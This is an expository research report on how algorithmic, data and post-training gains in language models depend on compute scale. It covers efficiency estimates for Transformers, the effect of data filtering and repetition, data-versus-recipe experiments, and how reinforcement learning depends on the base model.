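The analyst in that example would find no growth if they compared the models with the new method instead. The reference algorithm is the older method against which an efficiency gain is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. An ordinary, "dense" Transformer uses all its parameters for every token.

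The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to dense Transformers, because the mixture-of-experts design is assumed to improve efficiency by a factor of 2 at every scale. The 63% rate is of little use for forecasting how quickly today's methods will improve, because no developer is still choosing between a Transformer and an LSTM.

The growth rate of zero depends on that constant factor of 2, which may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two scaling studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models rises with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but if either study is right that the gain rises with compute, the models in the example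 would also become more efficient relative to dense Transformers.

The estimate also changes when compute is held fixed. Using the first version of the reconstruction, Forethought compares the gain from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of rising compute with the gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first was 21,400×, a doubling about every 7 months, and the second was 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the single switch to Transformers, and a different fixed budget would have given a different rate.

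### How far the curves can be trusted

All the large totals depend on a long extrapolation. At 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the experiments, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Frontier training compute in 2023 was some 65,000 times higher, so a small error in a fitted exponent greatly changes the result. With the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows 74-fold between those two points. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the advantage would grow only 38-fold. The reported statistical error on that exponent is 0.001, but it measures how tightly the points fit the line, not whether the line continues beyond them.

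The paper's revision illustrates the danger. Its first version put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure, and the current version does not explain the change. The gains measured in small models rose slightly, from 6.3 to 7.9 on the easier measurement and from 26 to 29 on the stricter one. But the ratio between the two fell from 4.1 to 3.7, which means the advantage grew more slowly with compute. The formula for the Chinchilla correction is the same in both versions, so most of the reduction in the total presumably came from extrapolating this slower growth to the frontier.

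A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the Transformer's gain. Gundlach and colleagues used settings from a careful 2017 study and left out variants developed after 2018, but they did adapt the design to large datasets. They switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network to prevent it from memorizing a small dataset, and this cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also found that one layer worked better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested. The improvement from removing dropout suggests they tuned the LSTM carefully, but it also shows how much one setting can matter. The best settings for a frontier-sized LSTM are unknown because nobody has trained one.

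The exponents also depend on how much of the loss is irreducible. The paper sets this floor at 1.9, while other studies place it between 1.68 and 2.01. Fitting the floor to the paper's data gave a value close to 1.9 for every model family. The paper also tests the effect of other values. The choice makes less difference in its experiments, where the best losses were around 4, than at the frontier. A model with a loss of 2.2 has 0.3 left to remove if the floor is 1.9, but 0.5 if it is 1.7.

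The reconstruction shows that a few architectural and training changes could explain most of the historical estimate, if their gains keep following the same curves as compute increases. It cannot show that architecture mattered more than data, because it included no experiments on data, which Patel and Han (2026) consider the main source of progress in pretraining.

Evidence from larger models gives some support to the direction of the result. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2017 translation experiments that introduced the Transformer. For English to German, the smaller Transformer beat the best earlier system with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23×. For English to French, the larger one roughly matched a combination of older models that had used 52 times its compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain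 of 91× for the same year in the first version of their paper, so the two methods agree to within a factor of about four. The comparison is loose, because the older translation systems were not all LSTMs and the tasks differ.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests with nanoGPT, a compact program for training small language models. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which should help at any budget, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly at large budgets. The compute-independent group gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline in the larger ones. That fits the prediction, but the methods never beat the baseline, and two model sizes are too few to show whether they would at larger scales.

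### Gains that shrink

An improvement can also lose value as models grow. Developers of new optimizers often claim that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten optimizers on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning the settings of each, including AdamW. The fastest ones adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. Their speed-up over AdamW was 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion.

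With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model 12 times larger takes about 144 times as much compute to train. If the speed-up kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters, and many current models are much larger than that. Two end points are a weak basis for this forecast, and the evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found little change in the scaling exponent with Muon, one of these matrix-based optimizers.

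Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. A new optimizer looks better when its rival is poorly tuned. Comparing unfinished runs is also misleading, because two optimizers can swap places when the learning rate falls near the end. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the optimizer SOAP had a smaller lead over AdamW in a model of 720 million parameters than in models of 124 and 210 million. But the larger model also processed more tokens per update, so model size may not be the only reason. In another setup with even more tokens per update, careful tuning put AdamW ahead. The paper also tested optimizers that use only the sign of each parameter's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower that parameter. They beat AdamW on small models when each update used enough tokens, but not on the larger model.

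The same small experiment could underrate the Transformer and overrate a new optimizer. Raising all small-scale results by one factor would not help, because the error depends on the method.

### Methods that make larger runs possible

Some innovations save no arithmetic but let developers train models that were previously out of reach. For example, engineers generally find that placing the normalization step before each layer makes training more stable as well as more efficient. If an old method becomes unstable and fails at 10²⁴ FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain at that scale may not exist, because no larger run with the old method reaches the same result, so the ratio has no numerator. At 10²⁰ FLOP, where both methods work, the gain from stability alone would be 1.

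Memory can impose a similar limit. The original Transformer can in principle read very long passages, but its memory demands leave the chips idle most of the time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how a 2019 method reduced the memory needed, with some loss of quality, and how later methods recovered most of that quality. The post describes these methods as probably very important but gives no figure for them. Mixture-of-experts models do little arithmetic per token, but the whole model has to be stored and its parts have to communicate. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a count of operations therefore misses much of the infrastructure these models need.

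Gains from keeping chips busy are easy to count twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but communication delays between them reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The extra chips alone increased useful compute by a third, and the engineers' work increased it by another half, for a total factor of 2. The company might report a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. An outside analyst who already credits the chips with the full doubling, and then multiplies by 1.5, gets a total of 3. Measured in logarithms, the engineers' work accounts for 58% of the increase, but it only reversed a loss that adding the chips had caused.

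A simple model shows the same dependence. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the usual product, algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 1, raising A alone to 10 changes nothing, while raising T alone to 10 gives a capability of 10. Raising both gives 100. In logarithms, algorithms therefore get 0% of the joint gain if they improve before compute and 50% if they improve after it. Under the usual product, A × T, they would get 50% in either order. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that the extreme case is realistic, but methods that only make larger runs possible resemble it more closely than they resemble a constant multiplier.

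### Research that follows the compute

Compute affects which methods researchers discover, as well as how much each method helps. A method that helps at 10²² FLOP and harms at 10¹⁸ will look like a failure to anyone who can only train at the smaller scale. As compute budgets grow, its advantage becomes harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, someone would soon discover it, because even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

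Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have developed methods suited to large compute budgets because they expected those budgets to grow. Economists call this directed technical change, in which the growing abundance of an input influences what people try to invent. If chips had remained scarce, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as some academic laboratories do today. They also could not have confirmed that a method designed for enormous runs worked.

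This makes it harder to say what compute contributed. Running today's methods at 2017 budgets measures how well those methods work with little compute, but not what researchers would have invented if they had been confined to those budgets for eight years. They might have achieved more than the fixed-compute estimate of 155× suggests, because they would have searched for different things. They might also have achieved less, because some useful ideas only came from experience with larger models. No set of training runs can show which, because that would require a different history of research.

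## Why the value of better data changes with scale

A developer can use a better architecture in a training run of any size, but the supply of good text is limited. Developers usually get better data by filtering, which means discarding the worse part of a large collection of web text. Filtering raises quality but leaves less text, which matters more in longer runs.

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of web text and keeps the best 10%, or 100 billion tokens. A training run of 100 billion tokens uses each of them once, so it has no need for the discarded text. A run of 4 trillion tokens takes 40 passes, or epochs, through the filtered text, compared with 4 through the unfiltered pool.

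Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model read 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. After about 16 epochs, further repetition brought little. They fitted a formula for effective data D′, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

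D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. However often a developer repeats the text, D′ never exceeds 16 × U. For the trillion-token pool, the formula gives these values:

| Training tokens | Epochs, filtered and unfiltered | Effective tokens, filtered | Effective tokens, unfiltered | Unfiltered tokens that one filtered token must be worth to break even |
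|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 and 0.1 | 0.10 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 10 and 1 | 0.78 trillion | 1.00 trillion | 1.3 |
| 4 trillion | 40 and 4 | 1.49 trillion | 3.72 trillion | 2.5 |
| 40 trillion | 400 and 40 | 1.60 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 9.3 |

If a filtered token is worth two unfiltered ones, the filter doubles effective data in the shortest run, which has 100 billion tokens, but reduces it by 20% in the run of 4 trillion. A developer who adds the filter and also moves from the shorter run to the longer one increases effective data about 30-fold. On a log scale, the filter accounts for 20% of that increase if we count it before the change in run length and −7% if we count it after.

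### What a repeated token is worth

The evidence for the formula is thinner than 400 models might suggest. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes these results as the only public set that covers many epochs, and notes that 214 of its 232 combinations of settings were run only once. In three of the other 18, the losses differed between runs by 0.17 to 0.36, as large as the typical error of the formulas that researchers fit to these results.

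Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on repeated text and on fresh text alone, then found how many fresh tokens gave the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that drop would take about 25 epochs.

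Repetition can also do active harm, which the formula rules out. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check finished with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. In their results, the extra loss from repetition is roughly proportional to

(extra epochs) × (parameters) / (unique tokens).

In the 4-trillion-token run, the filtered text has 39 extra epochs instead of 3, and a tenth as many unique tokens. This makes the quantity 130 times as large for the filtered text at any model size. However, 40 epochs is well beyond the 16 tested on this grid.

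Because the number of parameters appears in the numerator, repeating the same corpus harms a larger model more. With unique text fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the unique text grew in proportion to the model. A small, excellent corpus therefore becomes a worse choice as models grow, unless developers can find more text of the same quality.

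### The best filter for a given run

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) showed that the best data filter depends on compute, though it studied models that match images to captions rather than language models. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images. When training covered 128 million samples, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

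With another filter, keeping the top 10–20% of the pool was best in the shortest runs and keeping 40% was worst, but in the longest runs the order was reversed. Converting the scores to log-odds would not remove this reversal, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the declining value of data at each quality level separately, because they found that a single count of effective tokens could not describe a mixture of good and bad data. The trillion-token example leaves out this complication, since every filtered token in it is worth a fixed number of unfiltered ones. Goyal and colleagues also warned that the crossover might come later with a larger pool, because they trained their models by comparing samples with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

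### Data progress under another name

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what historical studies label algorithmic progress is data progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He also expects a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if there were enough of that data for the full training run. Nobody has released such a model, so it is easy to credit scale with gains that came from data.

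Millidge compares the rise in models' benchmark scores to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers have moved from nearly uncurated web pages to synthetic and expert-written material that closely resembles benchmark tasks. Training on this material makes newer models much better at those tasks. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. Some of the credit is also hard to divide between data and algorithms, since Millidge considers reinforcement learning the most important recent algorithmic advance but says it depends vitally on the datasets.

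He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence for this and is relying on experience in the field. To settle the question, he proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute every time. This would supply the combinations that historical comparisons lack.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the optimizer, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger corpus selected with a trained classifier.

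Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the split between parameters and tokens to find the best one for each combination. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss would have depended on the text used to measure it. They calculated compute-equivalent gains by finding the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or corpus matched the score of the older one.

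At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes. This supports Millidge's view, at least for small models and easy questions. But the corpora did not improve steadily. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han are not surprised, because such material may help little with questions based on ordinary English web text. The Pile might have done much better on a programming benchmark.

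The recipe figure probably understates what recipes have contributed at the frontier. Patel and Han think new recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, and runs this small cannot show that benefit. Because the runs all used the same tokenizer and short passages, they also exclude improvements to tokenizers and to the handling of long texts. The runs did not test synthetic data or newly commissioned expert writing, which are central to Millidge's argument. Most of the corpora are different selections from the same web crawl.

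### Why loss gives data less credit

The result seems to conflict with the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which attributes most of the historical efficiency gain to the switches to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling. One reader of Millidge's essay took the first version of their paper to imply that data had contributed a factor of 3 at most. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, replied that they do not claim data must account for the unexplained remainder, and that their estimates concern loss rather than performance on tasks.

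The same change in data can be worth very different amounts depending on whether it is measured by loss or by accuracy. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) tests models trained on 200 million tokens of Arabic plus text in a second language. Adding the second language reduced loss on Arabic text by as much as having two to three times as much Arabic would have. It improved accuracy on a set of school science questions by as much as a substantially larger increase in Arabic would have.

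Filtering can even improve a model's accuracy on test questions while worsening its loss. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied filters that score each document by its resemblance to a small reference set of high-quality text. Every filter kept enough text to avoid repetition, so the results show the effect of selection alone. Stricter filters generally made models of 350 million parameters more accurate on science questions. But beyond a point they usually raised the loss on the reference set, and with two reference sets the strictest filters left it higher than no filtering did. The filters favour documents that resemble the reference set and avoid those typical of the web, so they neglect the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web text.

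Critics also question how much of the progress came from paying experts to write data. Millidge estimates that two large data-labelling companies have revenues of around a billion dollars each, mostly from AI developers, but concedes that developers spend much more on compute. One critic adds that models keep improving in mathematics and computer security, although at least one leading developer appears to employ few specialists in those fields to label data. Others accept Millidge's account but still call the gains algorithmic progress, since finding and making better data is also research.

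### Near-independence of data and recipes

Patel and Han conclude that gains from data and from recipes are mostly independent. They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted an additive model in which each recipe and each corpus contributes a fixed number of points to the score. The additive model explained 88% of the variance in scores, leaving 12% for interactions and noise.

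Their compute-equivalent gains look much less independent. If the causes did not interact, the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would multiply to about 44×. Patel and Han measured the joint gain from changing both at 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. Both totals are calculated from their published figures. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the upper end of their error range for the joint gain compounds to only about 20×, while the lower ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26×. However, they warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars show.

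How we divide the joint gain of 15× between data and recipes again depends on which we count first. On a log scale, data account for 92% of the gain if we count them first and 52% if we count them second, assuming that both separate gains start from the 2019 pair. Data get the larger share either way, but the share left for recipes ranges from 8% to 48%.

Improvements in score can add exactly even when the compute-equivalent gains do not multiply. Suppose that at one budget the old recipe on old data scores 40, the new recipe alone scores 43, the new data alone score 46, and the two together score 49. Suppose also that cutting compute tenfold lowers the score by 6 points for each model with only one of the changes. The new recipe can then match the old score of 40 with about a third of the compute, a gain of 3.2×, and the new data can match it with a tenth, a gain of 10×. If the model with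 both changes also loses 6 points per tenfold cut, its gain is 32×, the product of the other two. But if it loses 9 points, a single tenfold cut brings it down to 40, and its gain is only 10×. Scores from one budget can't distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in how quickly each model's score changes with compute.

A high R² also does not show that an interaction is small. In the four invented scores at the start of this report, interaction accounts for 18 of the 40 points gained, yet an additive model explains 92% of the variance, more than the 88% that Patel and Han found. R² is high in this example because compute alone accounts for most of the variance.

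An additive model with a separate term for each of the seven recipes and seven corpora in Patel and Han's grid would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the 49 results were random. Correcting for this lowers the 88% to about 84%. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once, though they used at least three runs for their scaling curves, so they can't tell how much of the unexplained variance is interaction and how much is noise.

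Other experiments suggest that independence depends on which part of the recipe changes. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a new architecture with a standard one on two corpora, FineWeb and its more educational subset FineWeb-Edu. The fitted exponents for the new and standard architectures were 0.1168 and 0.1113 on FineWeb, and 0.1146 and 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu. By the formula for scale-dependent gains, a 100,000-fold rise in compute would increase the new architecture's advantage about 1.7-fold on either corpus, as we would expect if architecture and data barely interacted.

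Learning rates interact with data much more strongly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a filtered corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. The filtered corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one. Patel and Han's formula for the learning rate has a separate constant for most recipes but no corpus-specific constants. They checked that their learning rates were close to the best at the budget used for the grid, but some of the apparent difference between corpora may still come from how well the learning rate suited each one.

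### Choosing data with small runs

Developers can rarely afford to train a full-sized model on every candidate corpus, so they compare corpora on small models and assume that the ranking will hold. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora. For each pair of corpora, it checked whether the one that gave better results at a small size also did so at the largest. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and took about 2% of the compute used for the largest models.

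They also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small sizes and extrapolating, but none predicted the winner more efficiently than ranking the corpora at a single size. In principle, extrapolation should do better, because only a fitted curve can anticipate that one corpus will overtake another. Overtaking seemed common in their results, but they found it hard to distinguish from noise. When they retrained the 1-billion-parameter model with a different random start and data order, accuracy on most tasks varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some corpora. They used the same ten benchmarks as Patel and Han, so this variation also suggests caution about reading small differences in a grid of single runs.

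Wang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate makes small runs more reliable for comparing datasets. They ranked 23 corpora with a 125-million-parameter model and again with a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model used an ordinary learning rate, but their rank correlation rose above 0.95 when it used a much lower one. The small model performs worse at such a low rate, but its results depend more on how well the corpus matches the test text than on how well it suits one particular learning rate.

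Small runs also mislead because they repeat data less than long runs do. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mixture of ordinary web text and WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. A short run barely repeats the Wikipedia articles, so its best mixture contains a lot of them. A long run with the same mixture would repeat them many times, so its best mixture contains more web text.

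Zhou and colleagues looked for the best data mixture in training runs one-sixteenth as long as the target run. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the short runs gave a share of web text that was off by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when they also cut the Wikipedia articles to a sixteenth, so that the short runs repeated them as often as the long one would. For their smallest model, however, this correction increased the error from 25 to 55 points. They also kept model size fixed when they shortened the runs, so the experiment shows how to allow for a longer run but not for a larger model.

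All these tests cover only a small part of the range of compute up to frontier scale. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while frontier runs use several hundred thousand times as much. A ranking that is 80% reliable over a roughly 40-fold increase in compute could be much less reliable over an increase that large.

### Curation for larger models

Patel and Han suspect that data improvements like those they measured matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so filling some of it with junk hurts performance, while a large model may have room for the junk and still learn whatever is useful in the data. Large runs also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text many times.

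The best test of this conjecture so far is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained it.

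Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order to the training data. These documents harmed small models, but models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of this text than without it. Scrambled documents still show which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers expect false statements to do more damage than noise, since a model can't learn the capital of France from text that repeatedly gives the wrong city. In a small check of Common Crawl, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers to test questions as contradicting them.

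Filtering may still be worthwhile for frontier developers, because the unfiltered text needed more training to outperform the filtered text when the pool was larger. A model of 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, but about ten with a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, and the archive is 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested. They also compared the datasets mainly by loss, which may undervalue filters that improve benchmark scores.

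As training runs grow, loosening a filter could help long before removing it does. A filter that keeps 10% of the text may be too strict for a run that would still benefit from one that keeps 30%. On this evidence, Patel and Han are probably right that strict curation loses value with scale, but the point at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice is well beyond current budgets.

Their figure of 12.0× might still grow with scale, because the newer corpora are larger as well as better selected. At a typical 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were enough without repetition. A run of 4 trillion tokens would repeat OpenWebText more than 400 times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, OpenWebText could never be worth more than about 144 billion fresh tokens, however often it was repeated. Beyond some level of performance,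 no amount of compute would let a model trained on OpenWebText match one trained on a much larger corpus, so the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value. UltraFineWeb's advantage over a loosely filtered crawl of the whole web, by contrast, should shrink as compute grows and might eventually disappear.

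## Why the gain from post-training depends on the base model

Patel and Han compared corpora and recipes on base models, but the models people use have also been post-trained. How much post-training adds depends on the base model. In the four invented scores, post-training adds 2 points to the model with old compute and 20 to the one with new compute. Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming, can produce such differences because of how it learns.

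### Learning from mixed results

In a typical set-up, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the average for that problem. It makes the model more likely to repeat above-average attempts and less likely to repeat below-average ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

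Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly used batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. If every problem in such a batch were equally hard for the model, the formula would give these values:

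| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of a mixed group | Useful problems per batch of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 39 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 48 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 39 |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 0.8 |

A stronger base model gives reinforcement learning more problems to learn from, until the model solves most problems every time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left out of each batch any group of attempts at the same problem that all earned the same reward, and when they permanently dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

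Groups are mixed equally often at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but the weaker model has 90 percentage points left to gain and the stronger one only 10, so the chance of a mixed group does not determine the size of the gain. A weak base model can gain the most if it starts to improve, because early improvement makes mixed groups more common and so speeds up later improvement. Raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.01 makes mixed groups about nine times as common, so performance can stay flat for a long time before rising rapidly.

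*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two base models with different starting success rates. Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, started at 3.5% and improved after a delay. Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.3% and largely failed to learn. At those rates, about 43% and 5% of groups of 16 attempts, respectively, would contain both successes and failures. The models also differ in size, so the starting rate may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

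Models with the same average success rate can produce very different shares of mixed groups, meaning groups of attempts at one problem that include both successes and failures. A model that scores 10% might solve every problem on a tenth of its attempts, which makes 81% of 16-attempt groups mixed, or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, which makes none mixed. Developers can also help a weak base model by choosing easier problems, first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, or allowing more attempts. If the model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, increasing the group from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 1.6% to 6.2%. But Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that more attempts made no difference to the final result.

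### The same training on different bases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to a very large base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also tests whether reinforcement learning would work as well on a smaller base, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 training steps, the smaller model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size that scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Another model of that size, trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6%.

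The small model was evidently capable of the better performance, but its own reinforcement learning had not produced it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of base size, because distillation is a different method from reinforcement learning. As with DistilBERT, the distilled model's gain also depends on the training of a larger teacher.

Experiments that apply one procedure to many base models are easier to interpret. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation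 of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value.

Within the range they studied, each tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised a model's score by a roughly fixed number of points. This number was larger for models pretrained on more moves. Their formula is

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref),

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount. Because g differs between bases, the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. If g is 4 points for a briefly pretrained model and 8 for one pretrained longer, a hundredfold increase in C_RL adds 8 points to the first and 16 to the second.

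Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text. The checkpoints all came from one main training run, so they don't show how model size affects the pattern.

To separate the effect of size from that of data, Bansal and colleagues pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. The larger model was trained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, fewer than the typical 20, so the experiment may understate the effect of size. But Shen and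 colleagues also found that the number of tokens affected the rate of improvement more than the number of parameters did.

The content of those tokens seems to matter at least as much as their number. Bansal and colleagues' small model, whose pretraining text was one-fifth high-quality mathematics, began to benefit from reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens. At that point, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an openly published model that first learned mainly from web text. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, it improved accuracy on similar arithmetic problems by only 0.4 points on average. After 3.9 trillion tokens, it raised accuracy from 2.5% to 82%.

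A base model can also be ready for reinforcement learning on one task but not on another. An OLMo-2 base trained on 462 billion tokens scored 97.5% on questions about invented facts after reinforcement learning, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. No single measure of the base's strength would have predicted both results.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled exactly what their models had seen. They trained models of 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. When problems set in a second context made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve them, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that context. When they made up 1%, all of them simple problems with two operations,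 the models could learn to solve problems with up to 20 operations. This fits the calculation for mixed groups, since a model that never succeeds gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

### When a better base gains less

Even if better bases always finished higher, they would not always gain more. Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of reinforcement learning with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

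R₀ is the base model's starting success rate, A is the ceiling that rate approaches with training, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The largest possible gain is A − R₀. A better base model that raises R₀ and A by the same amount reaches a higher success rate without gaining more from training, as happened with Bansal and colleagues' larger model.

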